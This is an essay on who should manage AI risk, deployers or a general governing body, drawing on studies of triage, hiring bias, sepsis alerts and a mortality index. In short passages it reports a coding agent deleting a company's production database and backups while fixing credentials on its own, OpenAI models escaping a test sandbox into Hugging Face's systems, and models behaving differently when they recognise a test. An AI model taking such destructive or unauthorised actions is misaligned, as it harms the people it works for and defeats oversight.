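# Managing AI Risk Where Tools Are Deployed or Through General Governing Bodies

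## The question and the positions

Managing the risk of artificial intelligence (AI) means working out how an AI system could cause harm, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and what would prevent it. People disagree about who should do this work. Some would leave most of it to the organisations that use an AI tool for a particular purpose, since they can watch its effects case by case. Others want a public institution to oversee AI in every sector, because they doubt that a hospital or an employer could notice large-scale harm or would have much reason to prevent it. The disagreement sharpened with the arrival of general-purpose models, which many organisations adapt to different tasks.

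Such models can serve as a triage aid, a hiring filter or a coding agent. The evidence on all three uses includes versions of one model family, Anthropic's Claude.

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven general-purpose models the records of 39,375 patients at one university hospital in Thessaloniki and compared the answers with those of the physicians who saw them. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance, the models scored between 0.18 and 0.47 for urgency. Claude Sonnet 4 identified eye patients well and orthopaedic patients very poorly. These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison from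 November 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 reached 0.92 on the same kind of scale, though on written questions about breathing problems rather than hospital records. The Thessaloniki hospital's staff are best placed to find out whether the orthopaedic gap persists there, because they have the patients and know how the hospital divides work among its clinics.

A hiring filter is harder to judge from within the organisation that uses it. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) wrote pairs of fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans, and had 14 models decide who should get a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points across 24,024 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the Black-sounding names by 0.70 points, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured them by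 3.01, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable gap.

An employer would struggle to see any of this, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. Even with artificial pairs, the employer would need about a thousand to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, according to a rough calculation from the GPT-3.5-turbo figures. Gao and colleagues detected it without access to any employer's files. But they used invented candidates, one fixed instruction and one-word answers, and an employer who words the instruction differently may get a different gap.

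Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. Coding agents write and run software with little supervision. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* traces the deletion to a credential mismatch, which the agent tried to fix by itself, and to an interface at the cloud provider, Railway, that accepted destructive commands without asking for confirmation. PocketOS was in a position to know what the data was worth, Railway that its interface had no confirmation step, Cursor's maker what limits it had put on the agent, and Anthropic how the model behaved in testing. The danger came from the combination of these factors, and nobody knew all of them.

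### From training to use

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) identify seven roles in developing and using an AI system: chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build and run applications, platforms that support those applications, and end users. One company can fill several roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, holds data through YouTube, trains models and runs applications that use them.

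Most of the argument about oversight concerns the middle of this chain. A developer, or "provider" in EU law, is the organisation that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI tool in its own work, such as a hospital, bank, employer or public agency. Between them there is often a company, such as Cursor's maker, that builds a product on someone else's model. Curl and Rozenshtein count that company as a deployer, but the EU's AI Act does not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as giving separate obligations to model providers, system providers and deployers. The EU's division suits the database case better, with Anthropic as model provider, Cursor's maker as system provider and PocketOS as deployer, although it leaves no obvious place for Railway.

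Sometimes one organisation both develops and deploys a tool. OpenAI trains its own models and runs ChatGPT Health, a consumer service it launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the service on 60 cases written by clinicians and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Under a rule that relies on the deployer to judge the risk, OpenAI would be judging its own product.

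The deployment context is everything around a tool where an organisation uses it: the task, the users, the people it affects, the data, the procedures and the safeguards. The same model can produce different results in different contexts. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. With an improved model and better supervision, the machine did much better in Anthropic's offices than it had at first. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

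Two kinds of public institution may oversee the chain. A sector regulator oversees one field, such as medicines or banking, including the AI used in it. A general governing body, such as the EU's AI Office, oversees AI across all sectors. Both depend on information spread along the chain. The developer knows how it trained and tested a model but seldom learns what happens in a particular hospital ward, where staff know little about the training. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen these gaps, and that requiring providers to disclose information to companies further down the chain does not solve what they call the "many hands" problem, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that responsibility for it is fragmented.

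### Four kinds of risk

Different kinds of harm first become visible in different places. An error in one use of an AI tool hurts the people involved in that use, such as a patient whose dangerous condition a triage aid rates as minor. The deployer usually learns of such an error, perhaps too late for the patient, and can change its procedures.

Harm shared by many uses comes from a flaw that every application built on a model can inherit. Curl and Rozenshtein's example is a model that outsiders can trick into revealing its training data. Similarly, if many employers screen applicants with the same model, a two-point bias too small for any one employer to notice disadvantages the same group at all of them. Gao and colleagues report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, and that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action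 claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Those claims target the maker of the tool and cover a pattern that an individual employer's records might never reveal.

Deliberate misuse means using a model to do harm, such as writing phishing messages or hacking a bank. The person who knows the context best is then the wrongdoer, who will not file a risk assessment, and the victim may not use AI at all. Developers cannot simply remove the abilities that wrongdoers exploit, because honest users need them too. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a model that can discuss virology in detail might help with a bioweapon or a vaccine.

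A model can also cause harm without having been deployed. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of them was a research prototype the company never intended to release, so that model had no deployer whose judgement could have helped.

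These kinds overlap. The PocketOS deletion looks like an error in one use, but if Claude Opus 4.6 generally tends to take drastic shortcuts when its credentials fail, PocketOS was an early case of a problem shared by every company that gives the model similar access.

### Three claims

The view that deployers should manage AI risk contains three claims. Its supporters tend to state them together, each as a consequence of the one before:

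1. The knowledge claim: knowledge of the harm an AI tool may do lies mainly in the deployment context.
2. The duty claim: deployers should therefore carry the main duty to assess the risk.
3. The sufficiency claim: a general governing body is therefore unnecessary, or at most secondary.

An opponent of the knowledge claim can accept that hospitals know their patients, but argue that for some harms, including the gravest, the decisive facts can be found only by testing the model or comparing many deployments. Curl and Rozenshtein separate harms that depend on context from harms that do not. A fabricated picture may be satire or disinformation depending on how people distribute it, whereas sexual images of children are harmful in any setting. Curl and Rozenshtein think harms wholly independent of context are rare. This favours the knowledge claim, but less than it first appears to, because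 deliberate misuse also depends heavily on context, which is visible mainly to the person misusing the model.

The duty claim conflicts with a principle from accident law, that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. A party may know about a harm without being able to prevent it cheaply. The opposing claim is therefore that the main duty should rest with whoever can prevent the harm at least cost and has reason to do so, and that for many harms this is the developer. However, suppose a user relies on a plausible medical falsehood produced by an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein, who discuss this case, doubt that anyone can settle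 to general satisfaction which of these was cheapest.

The opposite of the sufficiency claim is that a public institution must be able to compare evidence across sectors and compel developers to test their systems, disclose the results and fix problems, which neither deployers nor sector regulators can do. If that is right, a general body is necessary no matter how well deployers do their part.

The list presents its claims as following from one another, but people stop agreeing at different points. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, grants that oversight at the point of use works for many day-to-day applications but still wants a regulator for the most powerful models. Ritchie's example is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its safeguards. A government can ask a few developers for it once, or ask thousands of intermediaries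 who have neither the expertise nor the means to provide it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, comes close to the sufficiency claim for a different reason. In an interview reported in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), Delangue said that existing law on cyberattacks is probably adequate if the authorities enforce and adapt it. That argument relies on courts and penalties after the fact rather than on any claim about what deployers know.

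### Who argues for what

John deVadoss made the case for regulating the use of AI and not the models in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, but the idea is older. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm, and that rules should apply to high-risk uses in areas such as health care and criminal justice. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compares a model to an electric motor, which may end up in a blender or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?* explains the comparison to mean that rules should apply to the blender and the bomb. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so is an interested party, makes the same point about hammers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument Ng draws on, hold that safety is not a property of a model.

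The analogies work best for tools that do nothing until someone uses them. But no customer was operating the models that broke into Hugging Face, and a coding agent takes steps that its user did not individually choose.

Among those who would regulate AI before deployment, Ritchie wants mandatory safety tests of models before release, arguing that governments make rules about seatbelts as well as driving. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a "lighter touch". The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) reports both positions, and its columnist suspects that the industry wants only regulation it designs itself.

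Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the few companies that spend the most on developing advanced AI, rather than particular models or uses. The rules would cover these companies' conduct as a whole, including how they guard against sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can burden development as much as rules on models do, because the cost of compliance deters customers. Rules on models usually apply above a certain amount of training computation, which they consider a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Their proposal deliberately leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, so it would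 not override deployers' judgement about them.

Sector regulators fall between the two poles. A medicines regulator is close enough to clinical work to understand the consequences of a missed emergency. It receives reports from many hospitals, while each hospital sees only its own, and it can compel compliance. Tech Policy Press supports regulating by use with the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still applies to them. But a general-purpose model does not stay in one sector. Claude may come under three different authorities in a hospital, a personnel department and a software company, or under hardly any in the software company. Ritchie expects several regulators to solve the same problem in inconsistent ways. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add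 that laws written for other industries fit AI companies badly, and that each new patch to those laws makes the next reform harder.

The claim that it is enough to manage AI risk where tools are deployed is much more plausible if it includes the work of sector regulators and the courts. Few people who want to regulate uses make the bolder claim that deployers can manage the risk on their own. Howard wanted rules for high-risk fields, and Delangue wanted enforcement. Their position is that deployers, sector regulators and the courts can manage the risk together without a general AI body, and advocates of such a body have to refute that position.

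## What deployers know that a central body does not

The idea that people close to a task know things a central authority cannot find out is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, where the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) considered whether one authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan their own part. Hayek thought the answer depended on which kind of knowledge mattered most. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody would have to choose them well. But much useful knowledge is not scientific. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. Hayek called this "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place".

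Hayek objected that even if such people reported what they know, a central authority would have to take in their reports as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, any of which may decide the case at hand. For example, a single triage score for Claude Sonnet 4 at the Thessaloniki hospital would blend its good results for eye patients with its very poor ones for orthopaedic patients. A regulator who received only the average would have no reason to worry about the orthopaedic clinic.

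Hayek also held that economic problems arise only when something changes, so he wanted the people who notice a change first to make the decisions. AI tools change too, sometimes without their users noticing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documents of 13 companies that develop or host models. None of the companies lets an outsider fully trace a published safety evaluation to the version that customers are using. A regulator's test may therefore describe a different model from the one in service, and a hospital's own test goes out of date in the same way.

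Hayek also argued that the "man on the spot" cannot decide from his surroundings alone, because he has to fit his decisions to what everyone else is doing. In a market, prices coordinate these decisions. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of users economise on tin without knowing why. Deployers of an AI model have no comparable signal. If a triage aid starts to miss heart attacks in one hospital, other hospitals get no warning from a price change, so some person or institution has to tell them. Hayek left room for this when he wrote that society can use local knowledge either by leaving the decision to the people who have it or by making the decision with their active cooperation.

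### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers reached a similar view of context by studying accidents. Aerospace engineers developed system safety in the 1950s for the intercontinental missiles the United States was building, as Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told MIT News. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) sets out her central idea that a single broken component rarely causes an accident. Usually several things go wrong together, or components interact in a way that nobody intended. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and engineers have to control it at that level.

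The classic software case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that another machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that investigators linked to patients' deaths in Tyler, Texas, but had hardware interlocks that limited the consequences. Someone who inspected only the faulty code would have had to judge both machines alike. The paper also warns against assuming that software is safe because it has run for a long time elsewhere. A hospital makes the same assumption when it picks a general-purpose model because millions of people already use it.

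Users found the faults in the Therac-25 and forced a slow manufacturer to respond, and meetings of the machine's user group helped to resolve them. This is evidence in favour of deployers. But Leveson and Turner also quote J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute, who observed that many users tested the interlocks of a new machine but few had the time or resources to assess its whole safety design. Rawlinson suggested that an independent panel analyse every new type of accelerator before anyone in a jurisdiction used it. The system view therefore does not automatically favour deployers, because the system includes designs that hospitals cannot inspect.

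Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a similar view to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Training models to refuse such requests is difficult because the email itself may contain only a mention of an approaching deadline and a request to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the attacker never has to show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails, including marketing.

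Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. A propagandist, for example, can ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

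In the phishing case, as in other deliberate misuse, the attacker has the context the model lacks, but the recipient's email provider can see the link. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify abusers afterwards than to make a model refuse them on the spot, since an investigator can review hundreds of queries from one account. That knowledge belongs to the company hosting the model, which is often the developer, and not to any individual customer. The phishing example is therefore a strong argument against relying on the model's own refusals, but it gives little reason to rely on hospitals and employers. Ordinary errors are better evidence for relying on deployers, though the essay mostly leaves them aside.

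### The same tool in different hospitals

Suppose a diagnostic tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly passes over 90 of every 100 who do not. A specialist clinic and a general practice use the identical tool. At the clinic 10% of patients have the disease, and at the practice 1% do. For every 1,000 patients, this happens:

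| | Clinic, 10% ill | Practice, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| All alarms | 170 | 107 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 7.5% |

If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

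At the clinic, about half of the tool's alarms are correct. At the practice, there are twelve false alarms for every correct one, so a doctor who sent every flagged patient for an invasive test would be testing mostly healthy people. Testing the tool alone can't reveal this difference, because testers measure sensitivity among the ill and specificity among the healthy, and neither figure depends on what share of a site's patients are ill.

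This alone is a weak case for local knowledge, though, because the practice needs only one number of its own to use the formula. A regulator could publish the tool's sensitivity and specificity with a chart, and any deployer could read off its own result. Hayek's difficulty becomes serious only if sensitivity and specificity themselves vary from place to place.

The history of one widely used tool shows that deployers know things a central body does not. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Chance gives 0.5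 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on patients from outside Epic's own studies and found an AUROC of 0.63. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes this as far below the advertised performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

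Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the researchers measured 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the supplier's figure held up reasonably well. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But the behaviour of its alarms still varied a great deal:

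| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The sepsis tool's scores run from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of its sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. Part of that gap is presumably due to tuning, since each site ran a slightly different model. Even so, at Emory's threshold Michigan would have missed more than the 40% of cases it misses at its own. Based on the published rates, the tool would also flag more visits in Michigan, roughly 190 of every 1,000 compared with about 50 at MetroHealth.

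The tool's alarms were more reliable at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. There, 20% of alarms were right, because the tool separated ill from well patients better than it did at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% would have been right. Neither hospital could have worked this out from the tool's published accuracy, and Wong and colleagues recommend that every institution using the tool validate it locally.

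This is the strongest evidence for the knowledge claim, but the hospitals had to do more than use the tool to acquire the knowledge. Analysts at each site had to collect a score for every patient every 15 minutes, apply the same clinical definition of sepsis and compare the two. Only the comparison showed that Michigan's cut-off was unusually low. The sites pooled their results but shared no patient data. Because the researchers had decided in advance to report each hospital separately, the summary figures preserved the local differences that mattered, which Hayek expected to be lost in statistics.

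### Language models in use

Language models are not trained on the patients of one hospital, but how they compared with conventional models still differed between two hospitals in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The study tested how well models predicted which patients sent home from an emergency department would return within nine days and need admission, using 100,000 visits at Weill Cornell Medicine and 10,000 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. At Weill Cornell, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.723 for the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reached 0.789, against 0.799 for a simple logistic regression on the hospital's structured records.

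The comparison is limited because the two hospitals used different commercial models and only 106 patients in the Vanderbilt sample came back, too few to tell 0.789 from 0.799. A more informative test in the study converted doctors' notes into numbers and fed them to the same conventional model. Its score fell from 0.723 to 0.666 at Weill Cornell and rose from 0.720 to 0.765 at Vanderbilt. Liu and colleagues think Vanderbilt's structured records already captured most of what predicts a return, which left less for a language model to add. The regression took under three minutes to train and run on an ordinary processor, while the language model needed two calls and more than a second for every patient. Stronger models now exist, but the case for buying one still depends partly on how a hospital keeps its records.

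The language a tool must handle can differ from one site to another. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a 2026 evaluation, tested models small enough for a hospital with limited resources to run on its own machines. The models failed significantly at complex reasoning and at following instructions on that hospital's French-language records, and the paper concludes that standard benchmarks miss such local features.

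Other facts do not exist until staff start using a tool. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those encounters, though follow-up found that no patient had suffered as a result. A reviewer in another country could have found the harmful recommendations in the transcripts, but learning how often clinicians adopted them required observing the clinicians, and that rate shows whether human review works as a safeguard there. The rate may differ in another clinic. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians' acceptance of such advice varied with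 their role, their specialty and how closely the tool fitted their existing work.

This affects how far a good test score can be trusted. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) treats benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, and attributes their limits more to unstated assumptions than to poor design. Benchmarks typically assume a clear question and a single answer, whereas patients ask vague questions and then ask more. According to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 makes the more general point that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

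*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) makes the most explicit argument for a limit to model testing. It defines "alignment" as the degree to which a system does what its users need and can oversee, and expresses a deployed system's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the deployment context. For example, two clinical tools could use the same model but handle a question about a drug interaction differently. One might pass the question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it answers. Testing *M* alone cannot distinguish these tools because *M* is identical in both.

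They supported the argument with two studies. In the first, two trained coders checked 11 well-known benchmarks, later extended to 16, for eight features that matter in use. None of the 16 measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. In the second, the researchers tested three models with four kinds of scaffolding and scored 180 transcripts. One kind instructed the model to help users verify its answers, which raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.33 with all four kinds.

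Neither study observed a live deployment. The second varied the model and the scaffolding, which a central laboratory can also do. The researchers showed that testers need to examine models together with their scaffolding. Their claim that the context *C* also matters rests on their reasoning and on other people's evidence, such as the sepsis study and the Kenyan clinics. Vishwarupe and colleagues also reply to the objection that companies already evaluate their deployed systems through usage data. They answer that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a deployer is meeting its own goals, but not whether users can check what the system tells them. A deployer may therefore have the best view of a tool without measuring whether users can check its output.

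### What testers can settle once

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on 2 May 2024 in a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe accepts several of their points but rejects the general rule, arguing that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its context. Deciding which takes skill, so O'Keefe finds a blanket statement that excludes either unhelpful.

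The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their argument, chiefly sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and bias. They also think studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. The two sides still disagree about how much falls under the exceptions.

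A correction to the essay shows why O'Keefe has a point. The essay originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a reader's objection that context matters here, because a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They still call it a worthwhile trade-off for a developer to make its model refuse all nudes. The model lacks the decisive fact with emails too, but refusing all emails would be absurd because it would block far more legitimate use. So the model can be the best place to act even when someone else has the relevant knowledge.

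One competent tester can settle questions that have the same, or nearly the same, answer for every deployer, such as whether a model can carry out a hacking attack from start to finish. A model with this ability has it in every organisation that uses the model, but a hospital that used it to sort patients would never find out. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to concentrate on early warning of such abilities, and the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own tests, was a warning of this kind. However, a test can only set a lower limit on ability, because somebody with better tools may get more out of the same model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

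Central testing can find flaws that a model carries from one deployment to another. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), researchers had physicians judge triage cases, then altered details of the patient's text that should make no clinical difference. Language models could approach the physicians' performance on the unaltered cases, but their advice was more sensitive to irrelevant changes in gender and tone, and they more often recommended unnecessary care. The researchers found this without a live deployment, although they list the lack of one as a limitation. A clinic would struggle to detect the sensitivity to irrelevant details because it sees each patient with only one gender and one way of talking.

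A bad result in such a test therefore applies more widely than a good one. It gives every deployer of the model a reason to look for the same flaw, even if some have safeguards that contain it, as the Therac-20 did. Michigan cannot use a good result to decide where to set its alarm. How many alarms are right, whether staff act on them, and what happens when the tool is wrong can only be learned from the patients and staff involved. A central body could ask for this information, but someone on site has to produce it.

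The organization that deploys a tool is also part of the context in which it operates. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that a technically sound model can do harm in an institution with poor incentives or weak oversight, and gives the example of a hiring system that learned from past hiring decisions to rank candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. Terren contrasts a multinational that has its own lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that buys an off-the-shelf tool and has little capacity to supervise it. The platform knows its clients and vacancies better than any regulator could, but it may not know that its own records make the tool unfair, and it would have to test the tool to find out.

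## How deployers assess a tool, and how often they do

To assess a tool, an organisation has to define the use, think through the harms, question the seller, test the tool, set limits on it, watch it and be ready to switch it off.

Epic, which supplies the sepsis model, also sells an End-of-Life Index that scores patients by how likely they are to die within about a year. A hospital can use it to choose patients for advance care planning, in which a doctor discusses what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Researchers at Stanford audited the index in primary care, on cancer wards and in general hospital medicine, and compared it with a model Stanford had built. Their paper, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, covers the testing, but a hospital would need the other steps too.

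### Before the hospital buys

The hospital starts by writing down which decision the score will trigger. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review from September 2026, advises health systems to begin with a specific clinical problem, the people involved and the existing workflow before looking for a model. For the index, that means deciding who receives the list of flagged patients, who talks to them and when. These details determine what counts as an error. Flagging a patient who dies eleven months later is a good choice for a planning conversation but a poor one for immediate hospice care. The index can also affect patients it does not flag, because doctors may come to rely on the list and stop having planning conversations with anyone else.

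An assessment loses its value if the tool's use changes. A hospital that bought the score to prompt conversations might later let it influence who gets an intensive-care bed, a use nobody had assessed.

The staff then list hazards. A patient the index misses may receive aggressive treatment they never wanted. A wrongly flagged patient faces a distressing conversation, and staff may treat that patient less vigorously afterwards. The index may also miss more patients in one ethnic group than in another. From this list the hospital can work out that it should measure the share of suitable patients the index flags and the share of flags that are right, both overall and for each ethnic group. It will not measure hazards that the staff did not think of.

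The US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in 2023. The framework's Map function covers the early assessment of a tool. An organisation records the tool's intended purpose, the setting and the people affected, examines any parts that come from other companies, and estimates how likely and how large the harms and benefits are. It should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. The other functions are Measure, which covers testing and monitoring; Manage, which covers the response to the results; and Govern, which assigns responsibility for all of this work.

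Much of the information that Map calls for is held by the supplier. The hospital needs to know which patients the supplier used for training and testing, how the tool performed for each group, and what has changed since. To collect such information on a standard form, the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of US state and local governments, wrote a FactSheet of 23 open questions about a system's design, data, testing and intended use, and more than 300 public organisations work with it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

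Vendors often treated the form as marketing or a formality, and many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need to judge the risk. The interviews suggest this was because vendors worried about competitors, legal exposure and how readers would interpret their answers. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge its quality. Kuehnert and colleagues, who had two AI governance experts read the forms, acknowledge that a procurement officer may lack the technical knowledge to assess the same claims.

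The vendors in this sample chose to fill in the form, sometimes because they wanted to join the coalition, so other vendors may disclose even less. But many of the forms go into a public registry, and a company might tell a customer privately what it would not publish. Kuehnert and colleagues still see the FactSheets as a useful way to start a conversation between buyer and seller, provided somebody then tests the product.

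### Testing on local cases

A hospital can test a tool without knowing the seller's trade secrets. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor needs at least "black-box access", the ability to enter cases and see the results. The auditor can also invent cases, such as the paired job applications that revealed small racial gaps in hiring models. An auditor cannot learn from black-box access alone what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and Cen and Alur would add further access when an audit must answer those questions.

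The Stanford researchers needed a yardstick for their test. They asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a set number of years, and counted the patients whose death would not have surprised them as the ones the models should flag. For the two inpatient settings, the results were:

| | Epic's index, general medicine | Stanford's model, general medicine | Epic's index, cancer wards | Stanford's model, cancer wards |
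|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Share of patients flagged | 11% | 38% | 21% | 75% |
| Observed cases for each predicted case | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

In every setting, at least 76% of each model's flags were right. Epic's index flagged 11 of every 100 general medicine patients. If exactly 76% of those flags were right, about 8 of the 11 were. Those 8 were only a fifth of the patients it should have flagged, so there would have been about 42 such patients, and the index would have missed about 33 of them. Stanford's model would have missed about 13.

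Doctors who used the index without testing it would probably have been satisfied with it, because most of the patients on their list belonged there and the patients it missed never appeared on a list. The fault became clear only when the index was tested on all the patients.

A weakness of the test is that it relied on clinicians' opinions about patients instead of counting deaths. If the clinicians were too pessimistic, Epic's index was better than it looks. The index also predicted too few cases, so Stanford could have caught some of the patients it missed by lowering the score at which it flags someone. Both Epic's index and Stanford's own model were less sensitive for Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other".

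Past records cannot answer every question about a tool, so a careful hospital next runs it silently, scoring current patients without showing the scores to the people treating them. This shows whether the live data feed works and how many alarms staff would face each day. It also avoids a problem with evaluating a tool already in use, where an alarm that leads a doctor to prevent the predicted illness looks like a false alarm in the records. But a silent run cannot show how often staff will follow bad advice. The Kenyan study could measure this because clinicians there were using the tool.

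Small hospitals may not have enough patients for these assessments. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points either way, a hospital needs roughly 92 patients who have the condition. At the rate of sepsis that Wong and colleagues found at MetroHealth, 1.8% of visits, that means about 5,100 visits. A hospital with 25 beds and an average stay of four days admits at most about 2,300 patients a year, so the test would take more than two years. Measuring sensitivity as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would take more than twenty years. Such a hospital has local knowledge in Hayek's sense but cannot turn it into a reliable estimate of the tool's sensitivity by itself.

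After testing, the hospital sets the alarm threshold and decides who will respond. At Stanford, raising the flagged share in general medicine from 11% to 38% would more than triple the number of conversations, and someone must have time for them. The person who receives the flag also needs the training and authority to overrule it.

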